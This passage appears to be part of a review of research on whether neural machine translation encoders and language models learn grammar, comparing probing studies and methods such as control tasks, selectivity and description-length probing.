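If translating teaches an encoder grammar, the language it translates into might affect what it learns. One would expect a target language with rich word forms to demand more attention to the forms of the source words. In the morphology study, Belinkov and colleagues found the opposite. They trained two-layer translators on the same Arabic sentences with different targets. The 2019 article gives the exact figures:

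| Target language | POS, word input (%) | BLEU, word input | POS, character input (%) | BLEU, character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.2 | 23.8 | 93.6 | 27.8 |
| German | 78.9 | 11.5 | 93.1 | 12.9 |
| Hebrew | 78.1 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 11.2 |
| Arabic (autoencoder) | 67.2 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 75.5 |

English has the simplest word forms of the three foreign targets and gives the highest POS accuracy. Hebrew, whose word structure is most like that of Arabic, gives the lowest. Accuracy on full morphological tags follows the same order. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that English is easier to translate into, so the model trained to do so is better overall and has better encoder states. Results for German and Czech sources fit the pattern, with POS accuracy 0.8 and 0.5 points higher when the target is English than when it is Arabic.

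If the target language matters because harder targets leave the translator undertrained, more data should shrink its effect. The layer study tested this with English as the source. At layer 4, POS accuracies for Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian targets spanned 1.4 points with 200,000 sentence pairs and 0.5 points with 2 million. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that the target language has little effect once the translator is good. Chinese is an exception. It had the lowest accuracy at both sizes, and with Chinese included, the range shrinks only from 2.6 to 2.0 points.

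Most of these differences are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for random variation in the choice of test sentences. As with Chang and Rafferty's target languages, variation between training runs could be as large as the differences themselves.

### The lazy encoder

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) argue that scoring whole tags hides the effect of the target language, because it mixes features that matter for translation with features that don't. They trained translation models from French into Italian, German and English on the same 1.3 million sentences, and probed separately for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives, and for the tense of verbs.

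Bisazza and Tump first checked whether a probe could succeed by memorising words. They assigned a yes-or-no feature to a random half of the vocabulary. A linear probe on the embeddings predicted it with 86% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 98%. The feature was arbitrary, so the probes had learned the answer for each word. They therefore split the vocabulary in two and tested each probe only on words absent from its training data. Later studies address the same problem with control tasks.

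After this change, the embeddings did no better than always guessing the most common value on any of the three features, even for frequent words. The states of the third LSTM layer, the top one, did clearly better on every feature. So in these translators, the probe could read number, gender and tense only from states that reflect context. This is plausible for French, where the article in *la pomme* ("the apple") shows that the noun is feminine. A state that retains information about *la* would let the probe get the gender right even if the embedding of *pomme* didn't encode it.

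The target language had little effect on accuracy for number and tense but a large effect on accuracy for gender. Gender accuracy was highest with Italian as the target, lower with German and lowest with English. Italian nouns often have the same gender as their French counterparts, German nouns often don't, and English barely marks gender. Translation quality can't explain these differences, because it followed a different order, with BLEU scores of 39.4 for English, 32.6 for Italian and 25.4 for German.

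Italian is also the closest relative of French among the three target languages, which could affect accuracy in other ways. To isolate the effect of gender marking, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian training data with its masculine form. The new translator had a slightly better BLEU score (33.2) but much lower gender accuracy. They conclude that an encoder learns a grammatical feature mostly to the extent that it carries over directly to the target words. A single translator trained on all three targets had an average gender accuracy of 77%, compared with 68% for the separate ones, so having to mark gender in Italian seems to have improved its encoder states for the other targets too.

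### Where the two groups disagree

Bisazza and Tump say openly that their results differ from those of the morphology study, and suggest that the differences between targets there were small and possibly not significant. In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and call for a more thorough study. The experiments differ in many ways:

| | Belinkov and colleagues, morphology study | Bisazza and Tump |
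|---|---|---|
| Source languages | Arabic, German, Czech | French |
| Translation data | about 200,000 pairs | 1.3 million pairs |
| Labels | POS tags and whole morphological tags | number, gender and tense separately |
| Words with ambiguous labels | included | excluded |
| Same words in probe training and test | yes | no |
| Probe | one hidden layer | linear |
| Best target language | the easiest to translate into | depends on the feature |

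Both groups may be right about the target language. A hard target could lower the accuracy for all features when there are only 200,000 sentence pairs. Most of the differences in the layer study shrank with more data, which supports this. The effect would be weaker with 1.3 million pairs, leaving the differences that depend on a particular feature. The scores for whole Arabic tags can't rule out such differences. For example, translating into Hebrew, which marks gender much as Arabic does, might have improved the encoding of gender while everything else got worse.

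The disagreement over embeddings is harder to settle. The vocabulary split can't be the whole explanation, because Musil also tested only on unseen words, and a Czech translator's embeddings still predicted part of speech with about 95% accuracy. The labels may explain the difference, since Musil's probe had to tell nouns from verbs, while Bisazza and Tump's had to tell feminine nouns from masculine ones. Embeddings could group words by part of speech without grouping them by gender. The training data also differed. Musil counted each word form once, whereas Bisazza and Tump trained on running text, where a few frequent words supply most of the examples, so a probe is less likely to learn a rule that covers the rest.

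Part of speech also usually carries over in translation, since a noun in one language mostly becomes a noun in another. If Bisazza and Tump are right, representing part of speech helps an encoder translate into almost any target language, and the choice of target should matter as little as it did for most languages in the layer study.

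## Do the findings hold for Transformers?

Nearly all the encoders in the experiments so far are recurrent, but by 2018 most new translation systems used Transformers. Self-attention gives every position direct access to the whole sentence, so a single Transformer layer could supply most of the context that a POS tag or phrase label depends on.

Residual connections could also change what a probe finds. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, note that these connections carry each subword's embedding upward past the attention, which supports the usual practice of treating a state as the representation of the word at its position. But a probe on a high layer may then be relying mostly on the word's identity, which would be enough to predict about nine in ten POS tags correctly but would help much less with grandparent constituent labels.

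### POS tags and short phrases

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained six-layer Transformers to translate English into seven languages. The models read whole words, so each word had one state and one label. They then froze the encoders and trained probes for 17 POS tags, 80 semantic tags, names of people and places, and chunks. Chunks are short phrases that don't nest, so their 22 labels are similar to the parent labels of earlier experiments.

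The table shows POS precision (the share of predicted tags that are correct) and how often the probe produced the wrong number of tags for a sentence. Layer 1 is the first encoder layer, labeled layer 0 in the study.

| Target language | Sentence pairs (millions) | POS, layer 1 (%) | POS, best layer (%) | POS, layer 6 (%) | Wrong length, best POS layer (%) | Wrong length, layer 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
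| Turkish | 0.2 | 68.5 | 68.5 (layer 1) | 62.8 | 52.1 | 54.8 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 84.5 | 87.1 (layer 2) | 82.1 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Finnish | 3.0 | 86.9 | 87.6 (layer 2) | 80.4 | 12.4 | 33.3 |
| Russian | 9.1 | 89.5 | 92.0 (layer 5) | 89.5 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Chinese | 23.9 | 90.8 | 92.6 (layer 2) | 83.0 | 7.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 25.7 | 91.1 | 93.2 (layer 3) | 87.8 | 4.5 | 24.1 |
| Czech | 51.4 | 91.1 | 93.2 (layer 3) | 87.1 | 5.4 | 19.1 |

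For five of the seven target languages, POS precision peaks at layer 2 or 3, and it is always lower at layer 6 than at its peak. Chunk precision follows a similar pattern. With German as the target, it falls from 93.9% at layers 3 and 4 to 89.9% at layer 6. Semantic tagging works best in layers 4 to 6 for every target language, though the upper layers add only a point or two. Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that lower layers hold more syntax and upper layers more semantics, as others had found for recurrent encoders.

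The probe makes this conclusion less certain. It is a small decoder that writes out the labels one after another, so it must also predict when to stop. It gets the length wrong more often in the upper layers. With German as the target, POS precision falls by five points between layers 3 and 6, while the share of sentences with the wrong number of tags rises from 4.5% to 24.1%. If the decoder skips one tag early in a sentence, all the later tags may be matched to the wrong words.

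Length matters much less for the semantic tags, because their test sentences average 6.4 words, compared with 21.2 for POS tags and 23.5 for chunks. Sentence length could therefore explain part of the contrast between syntax and semantics. Li, Ji and colleagues also got high POS accuracy from the final states of a Transformer translation encoder, which suggests that the top layer still contains most of the information.

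Unlike the single-state probes of earlier experiments, the decoder also has an attention head that can draw on the states of all the words. It can therefore combine information about a word and its neighbours itself, which probably helps most in the lower layers, where the encoder has combined less of this information.

POS precision at the best layer rises or stays level with each increase in training data. Raganato and Tiedemann relate the scores to translation quality, but the scores follow the amount of data more closely. The Czech system has half the BLEU score of the German one (17.4 against 34.5 on the 2018 test set) but equal POS precision. The very low Turkish figures should not count as evidence against Transformers. LSTM encoders trained on a similar amount of data reached 87% to 90%, but their probes didn't have to produce the right number of tags. The probe behind the Turkish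 figures did, and it got the number wrong for about half the sentences.

The study doesn't compare Transformer states with word embeddings or a most-frequent-tag baseline, so it can't show whether the states do better than either. It offers some support for the earlier finding that encoders learn similar things whatever the target language. When the researchers gave the Turkish system the German system's encoder and kept it frozen, the BLEU score rose from 6.2 to 6.9.

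### Phrases in the attention weights

None of these tests goes beyond short phrases. Mareček and Rosa looked for longer ones, using the attention weights of Transformer translation encoders instead of their states. In about two thirds of the attention heads, they found runs of neighbouring positions that put nearly all their weight on the same position. For example, "through", "the" and "woods" might all attend to "woods". These runs often looked like phrases, and their lengths varied between heads, like short phrases inside longer ones.

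They turned this observation into a parser that needs no labelled data. The parser treats every run as a possible phrase, scores it by the strength of the shared attention, and adds up the scores across all heads. It then adjusts the scores so that short phrases have no advantage, and searches for the best-scoring tree in which every phrase has two parts. To evaluate the result, they counted how many phrases didn't cross any phrase in an ordinary parser's tree.

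For English, the trees extracted from the Transformer's attention had an F1 of about 33. The best simple baseline, a balanced tree that ignores the words, had 27, and the same procedure on a Transformer with random weights gave 22. For German, the extracted trees reached 43 to 44, the balanced tree 35 and the random network 29. Training on translation therefore produced attention patterns that match phrase boundaries better than chance. The procedure trains no probe on labels, so the match can't come from a probe learning the phrases.

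The English result is less convincing than the German one. Mareček and Rosa point out that English trees branch strongly to the right, so a tree that always branches to the right might have been a harder baseline than a balanced one. Raganato and Tiedemann did use a right-branching baseline when they extracted dependency trees from single attention heads. It scored 35.1, and their best head scored only 38.9. The phrases that Mareček and Rosa extracted also have no labels, so their results don't show whether a Transformer encoder represents the type of a phrase, let alone the types of the second and third phrases above a word.

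### Which states lie close together?

A probe can use only a small part of a state. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, instead compared whole states. They trained a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a six-layer Transformer to translate between English and German, ran 100,000 new sentences through each, and recorded the final encoder states. For each occurrence of a word, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the occurrences whose states had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

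They first checked how many of these neighbours were also neighbours of the word's embedding in the same translation model. If $N^H$ is the set of neighbours according to the state and $N^E$ the set according to the embedding, the measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N^H \cap N^E|}{|N^H|}$$

If four of the ten neighbours of "walk" are also neighbours of its embedding, coverage is 40%. Low coverage means that the encoder has greatly changed which words count as similar. Ghader and Monz also calculated the share of neighbours that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists as synonyms, antonyms, or more general or more specific terms. For German, they used its counterpart GermaNet.

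For their syntactic measure, they took the parse tree of the smallest phrase containing each word and removed the words. They then scored how well the remaining tree matched the corresponding one for each neighbour, as one scores a parser's output against the correct tree.

| | English, LSTM | English, Transformer | German, LSTM | German, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours shared with the embedding | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
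| Neighbours related in WordNet or GermaNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Phrase match (precision and recall) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Matching POS tags | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

In the Transformer, states lie close together mostly when their words have related meanings. In the LSTM, related meaning matters less, and neighbouring states more often come from words in similar phrases. Ghader and Monz conclude that the Transformer captures word meaning better and the LSTM captures syntax better. The Transformer's advantage in meaning is large in both languages, but the LSTM's advantage in syntax is clear only in English. Ghader and Monz also trained only one network of each kind per translation direction.

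These results also don't imply that a probe would find less syntax in the Transformer. Cosine similarity uses all the numbers in a state, so if the residual connections preserve much of the word's embedding, word meaning can dominate the comparison even when the state contains just as much syntax. Musil had already found with Czech embeddings that vectors arranged very differently can give almost the same POS accuracy.

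The LSTM's two directions also differ. For English, only 12% of the forward states' neighbours are neighbours of the embedding, compared with 24% for the backward states. The forward percentage drops towards the end of the sentence. This supports Chang's suggestion that the top layer of a left-to-right encoder may no longer identify the current word precisely.

### How much of the word survives?

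Voita and colleagues measured directly how well each layer preserves the input word. Besides their translation model and left-to-right language model, they trained a masked language model of the same design, which fills in hidden words as BERT does. They then collected five million states per layer for the 1,000 most frequent words and subwords, and sorted the states into a large number of clusters. The measure is the mutual information between the word $w$ and its cluster $c$:

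$$I(w;c) = \sum_{w,c} p(w,c) \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

This is zero if the cluster gives no clue to the word, and it is highest if each cluster contains only one word.

The information falls slowly from layer to layer in the translation encoder and much faster in the left-to-right model. In the masked model, it first drops and then recovers in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the word at each position. Voita and colleagues got nearly the same curves in a second test. They mixed 1,000 states of a word such as "is" with 9,000 states of similar words such as "are" and "was", and checked how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

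These results are more reliable than most comparisons of training tasks because the researchers repeated the experiments with different initial weights, amounts of data and target languages. The training task affected the states much more than the initial weights did.

They also measured how much each layer changes the states. In the translation encoder, each layer changes them less than the one before. The states of frequent words change more than those of rare words, and the states of prepositions and conjunctions are among those that change most. Many of these words have several grammatical functions, so it makes sense for the encoder to add more context to their states, although the experiment doesn't show that this context is grammatical.

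The translation encoder also preserves word position well. Even at the top layer, the states are still roughly ordered by where each word stands in the sentence. This and Raganato and Tiedemann's finding that information about sentence length fades after the third layer can both be true, because a rough position is not enough to write exactly 21 tags for a 21-word sentence.

### Translation encoders since 2025

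A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that predicts POS tags or constituent labels from a translation encoder. The closest experiments probe large public translation models for other properties.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, tested four Transformer models, including mBART, which translates between 50 languages, and NLLB, which covers more than 200. They took English and French sentences from European Parliament debates and put one error into each, such as a wrong article or preposition, or a singular noun in place of a plural. They then trained a linear probe to predict from a word's state whether the word was wrong.

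The probes' scores rose through roughly the first half of the encoder layers and then mostly levelled off. Noun errors in particular are a good test of whether the states capture context. "House" is correct after "this" and wrong after "these", so the probe can succeed only if the state of "house" reflects the mismatch with the surrounding words.

Issam and colleagues also found that the state of the wrong word generally moves closer to the state of the correct word in higher layers. They conclude that the encoder detects the error and then corrects it. Some of this convergence may happen without any correction, since both states take in information from the same neighbouring words. Translation models that the researchers trained further on sentences with errors provide better evidence of correction. These models lost much less translation quality when the input contained errors, and the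 errors became harder to detect in the upper half of their encoders.

In *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation*, Ma, Pastells and colleagues (2025) probed the encoder states of NLLB, mBART and a smaller OPUS-MT model for passive English sentences. The probe had to predict whether the human translator had used the most common Chinese passive form, which is mainly used for unpleasant events, or an active sentence. Accuracy tended to be higher in the deeper layers of the 12-layer NLLB and mBART encoders, but it peaked at layer 3 of the six-layer OPUS-MT encoder.

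Shi and colleagues' probe had a different task, which was to recognise the voice of the English sentence. Ma and colleagues selected the passive translations for their negative content, so their probe may simply detect whether the event is unpleasant. Their test set is also too small to rank neighbouring layers. It contains 45 sentences (20% of 225), so a single sentence changes the accuracy by more than two points.

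### Evidence from language models

Most probing research now concerns language models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in Transformer language models, collected up to July 2025. It excludes recurrent networks and all models with a separate encoder and decoder, including translation models.

Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have raised this figure, since failed experiments are less likely to be published. The figure is also weak evidence of how well any model handles grammar. The share of successful probing studies hardly differed between kinds of syntax, although tests of the models' behaviour showed clear differences. The number of probing studies on bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, possibly because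 researchers had become more aware of the method's limits.

Among 56 studies that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results. This is broadly similar to the POS and error-detection results for translation encoders, but the causes may differ. In the review, 58% of the results come from BERT and its variants, and Voita and colleagues found that a model trained like BERT rebuilds the identity of each word in its top layers. A translation encoder isn't trained to do this, so BERT's upper layers are a poor guide to it.

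According to Limisiewicz and Mareček, early comparisons found that part-of-speech probes on BERT, a Transformer, were not much more accurate than probes on the recurrent ELMo. Newer studies cover larger models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, with up to eight billion weights, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

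In English, linear probes predicted inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer, while their accuracy on dictionary forms started at 80% to 100% and declined with depth. In Turkish, accuracy on dictionary forms fell from 95% to 25%. The probes also had high selectivity for inflection (0.4 to 0.6) but almost none for dictionary forms, so much of their accuracy on dictionary forms may come from memorising. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat uneven, because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from.

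They also confirmed that the path through the residual connections preserves more information about the word than the attention outputs do. In the middle layers, accuracy on dictionary forms was about 60% to 90% on the full states but only 20% to 40% on the attention outputs. The gap for inflection was much smaller. The high accuracy on inflection probably depends heavily on the form of the word, since inflection is already easy to predict in the lowest layers, where little context is available.

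Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied how parts of speech are arranged inside Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, is meant to stand for something recognisable. They trained probes to predict 17 POS tags from the resulting list of about 131,000 features.

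| Input to the probe | POS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3's input embeddings | 88 |
| States at layer 30 | 92 |
| Sparse features of those states | 88 |
| Sparse features, with a random tag for each word type | 54 |

Context adds four points, almost the same gain that Belinkov and colleagues found between layer 0 and layer 1 of their LSTM translators. The tag sets and texts differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. Bondielli and colleagues may have underestimated the gain because they represented each split word by its first piece, and a left-to-right model like Llama 3 processes that piece without access to the rest of the word.

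No single feature corresponded to a part of speech. For each tag, the researchers chose the most useful features, enough for at least one to be active on 95% of the words with that tag. This took 498 features, and a probe using only these was about as accurate as one using the whole list. When they replaced all 498 with random features, accuracy dropped to about 24%. The groups overlapped. For example, features chosen for nouns were often active on adjectives.

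Shi and colleagues had also found part-of-speech information spread over many units in LSTM translators, so the two kinds of network look alike in this respect. But the size of a group of features partly reflects how many words the category contains. English has few determiners, so a handful of features that each respond to one word can cover them all. Nouns and verbs need larger groups because there are so many of them. Bondielli and colleagues therefore caution against taking a small group as a sign of a more abstract category.

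## Does the accuracy belong to the states or to the probe?

When Bondielli and colleagues gave every word type a random tag, their probe of Llama 3 still got 54% of the tags right. Llama 3 can't have learned those tags, because they didn't exist until the researchers assigned them. The probe must have recognised individual words from the features and learned their tags from the labelled examples. A probe can learn real POS tags in the same way, and if it does, its accuracy is no evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

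Hewitt and Liang (2019) write in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Bisazza and Tump had encountered this problem a year earlier, when their probes learned an arbitrary feature of French words.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to measure how well a probe can memorise. For POS tagging, the procedure has four steps.

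1. Draw a random tag for every word type, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Walk" might get the tag for numbers, "the" the tag for past-tense verbs, and "woods" the tag for prepositions.
2. Relabel all the training and test sentences with these tags. "Walk" now has the number tag in every sentence, whatever its role.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same states with the new labels.
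4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Related words have unrelated tags in this task, so the probe has to learn each word separately. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training text, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, the language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, using the Penn Treebank.

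| Probe | POS accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises POS accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6, so almost all the extra capacity is useful only for memorising. A much smaller hidden layer, less training data, and the right amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) each help, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, doesn't.

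Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. The linear probe could have done so too, since it learned the random tags of most words.

### A different ranking of layers

Several studies have found that ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher POS accuracy than its second. The table shows the linear probe's results for both layers and for an untrained LSTM that receives ELMo's word vectors.

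| States | POS accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has 0.6 points higher accuracy than layer 2 but 5.4 points lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from layer 1. The untrained LSTM nearly matches layer 2 in accuracy but has much lower selectivity, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech.

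The reversal comes almost entirely from control accuracy, which falls by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while POS accuracy falls by only 0.6. The probe on layer 2 therefore has less opportunity to rely on word identity, but that doesn't mean layer 2 contains more information about parts of speech. The same doubt applies to LSTM translators whose POS accuracy peaks at layer 1, the contextual layer closest to the word embeddings.

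Selectivity can still change conclusions about layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, predicted 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from the states of ten language models. For their control, they used a common variant that shuffles the labels among the words. In BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth in 30% of cases by raw score, but in only 7% by selectivity.

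### How many bits do the labels cost?

A probe that memorises needs many examples, because it learns each word separately. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use this to give better scores to probes that learn from fewer examples.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the encoder states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability one half takes one bit, and a nearly certain one takes almost none.

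Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, Alice doesn't send him its weights. She sends the first block of labels without a probe, and both of them then train identical probes on it. She uses that probe to send the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, $n$ words in the first block and $B$ blocks in all, the length of the message in bits is

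$$L = n \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 q_b(y_j \mid h_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the state of word $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_b$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

Suppose there are 800 words, four possible tags, and two kinds of vector, A and B. The A vectors group words by part of speech, and the B vectors are random. After training on all 800 words, probes on both kinds tag 95% of the test words correctly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the probe gives the correct tag the same probability for every word in a block.

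| Words in block | Words the probe has trained on | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.3 | 174 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.8 | 129 |
| Total | | | 323 | | 703 |

Without any probe, encoding the tags would take 1,600 bits. Both kinds of vector shorten the message, but B requires more than twice as many bits as A because its probe took longer to learn.

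Like Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov used ELMo and the Penn Treebank. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the training text had 950,000 words.

| ELMo states | POS accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | POS code (thousand bits) | Control code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

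At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the sentence. But the code for the random tags is 75% longer, because the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. At layer 1, the real tags take only about 0.1 bits per word to encode, compared with 5.5 bits for a code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely.

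Code length also ranked the layers more reliably than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov retrained the probes from different random starts, layers 1 and 2 sometimes swapped places in accuracy, but layer 1 always had the shorter POS code. This supports the view that ELMo's second layer is more selective because it makes words harder to recognise, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

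Voita and Titov also tried a code that counts the probe's weights directly toward its length and removes unneeded units. At layer 1, the POS probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 272 and 260. The probe therefore needed a simpler rule for the real tags than for the control labels, as well as fewer examples.

Description length still depends on some of the experimenter's choices. The online code depends on the probe's design and training, and the other code depends on assumptions about which weights are likely. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that one can choose these assumptions to favour certain probes. In Voita and Titov's tests, though, code length was much more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones for eight of the ten probe sizes, but the real tags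 had the shorter code for all ten.

### Should a probe be small or large?

Supporters of linear probes want the result to depend as much as possible on the states. Selectivity results favour linear probes. In the ELMo experiments, a linear probe was almost as accurate on POS as probes with a hidden layer and had much less capacity to memorise. Li and Subramani found the same pattern in newer language models, where probes with a hidden layer predicted a word's dictionary form better than linear ones but were less selective.

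However, translation training doesn't require a network to store grammar in a form that a linear probe can read, so a linear probe may miss information that is present. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the word on which each word depends, their simplest probe was correct in 89.0% of cases, and a probe with two hidden layers was correct in 93.9%. They accept that a larger probe may be worth using for such a task.

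Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the most accurate probe available when the aim is to measure how much information a state contains about a label (their mutual information). A weak probe underestimates this amount, and a more accurate one gives a closer estimate, whatever the probe's size. They therefore reject the distinction between a state that encodes the grammar and a probe that has learned the task, because a probe can't learn to predict labels from information the state doesn't contain.

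They also object that control tasks don't resemble language, because a control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

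A probe's accuracy doesn't show where its information came from. If the probe learned from the treebank that "walk" is usually a noun, it can use that fact to label words correctly, even though the fact didn't come from the encoder's training on translation.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of the argument for the best probe. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same states, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the states. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much grammar in the states as in the original sentence. The same would be true of an untrained network, so the result would be about English rather than the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should measure how easily a probe can extract information, and mention Voita and Titov's work in this context.

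*Pareto Probing* proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each kind of vector and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. They keep the probes that no other probe beats on both counts, and these form a curve. One of their measures of complexity is the size of a linear probe's weights, and another is how well a probe can fit its training data with the labels shuffled.

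The plots show why simplicity can't be the only aim. When a linear probe's weights were most tightly limited, vectors that identify only the word gave better POS accuracy than BERT's states. The word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can use little else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, these vectors and fastText embeddings beat BERT at every level of complexity measured this way.

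Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that POS tagging is too easy to be a good test, since a lookup table gets 86% of English tags right in their data. When they had probes predict whole dependency trees, BERT's curve was well above fastText's in English. They want researchers to use harder tasks, which is also a reason to prefer phrase labels to POS tags. The ranking can still depend on the measure of complexity, and they call the choice of measure an open problem.

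The two camps are partly answering different questions. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there, so a claim that an encoder lacks something needs a strong probe. But a strong enough probe may also do well on untrained states, so a claim that translation training made grammar easier to read from the states needs a limit on the probe or a measure of the effort it takes.

### Words the probe has never met

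Memorising word types doesn't help a probe if every test word is new to it. Musil, as well as Bisazza and Tump, therefore split the vocabulary between training and test. This is simple for embeddings, but encoder states come from whole sentences, and two sets of English sentences will always share words such as "the". Testing only on new words doesn't solve the problem, because they are mostly rare.

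*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this problem by comparing two groups of words with similar frequencies. The researchers split the labelled sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on one. Words that occur only in that half count as seen, and words that occur only in the other half count as unseen. Any difference in test accuracy between the groups should come from memorising. The researchers applied the method to POS tags in a Czech-English Transformer translator that reads whole words.

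| Input | Probe | Training sentences | Seen words (%) | Unseen words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 |
| Embeddings | linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Embeddings | one hidden layer | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Encoder states | linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Encoder states | linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Encoder states | one hidden layer | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

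With a linear probe and 30,000 sentences, encoder states give the same POS accuracy on words the probe saw in training as on words it didn't. This is the most direct evidence that a translation encoder's POS accuracy can belong to its states. The model had whole-word embeddings, so the probe also couldn't recognise a new word by its ending.

Memorising can also reverse the comparison between embeddings and encoder states. A probe with a hidden layer is more accurate on embeddings for seen words (98.4% against 97.7%) but more accurate on encoder states for unseen words (96.1% against 94.2%). Most words in an ordinary test set are seen, so its results can understate what the encoder adds.

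If a word occurs in ten sentences, the chance that all ten fall in a given half is only about one in a thousand, so common words almost never enter the comparison. This limits the method, because common words include those like "that", whose part of speech depends most on context.

Newer studies use similar splits. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They ran no control task because they kept all test words out of the probe's training data, which already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising an answer for each word.

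A probe can also memorise combinations of words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) rule this out in one experiment in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. Their probes use a language model's states to predict how likely a token is after the one or two tokens before it. No pair or triple of tokens in the test data occurs in the probe's training data, though all the single tokens do. The control task gives each combination a random value, so memorising the training combinations can't help with the test ones.

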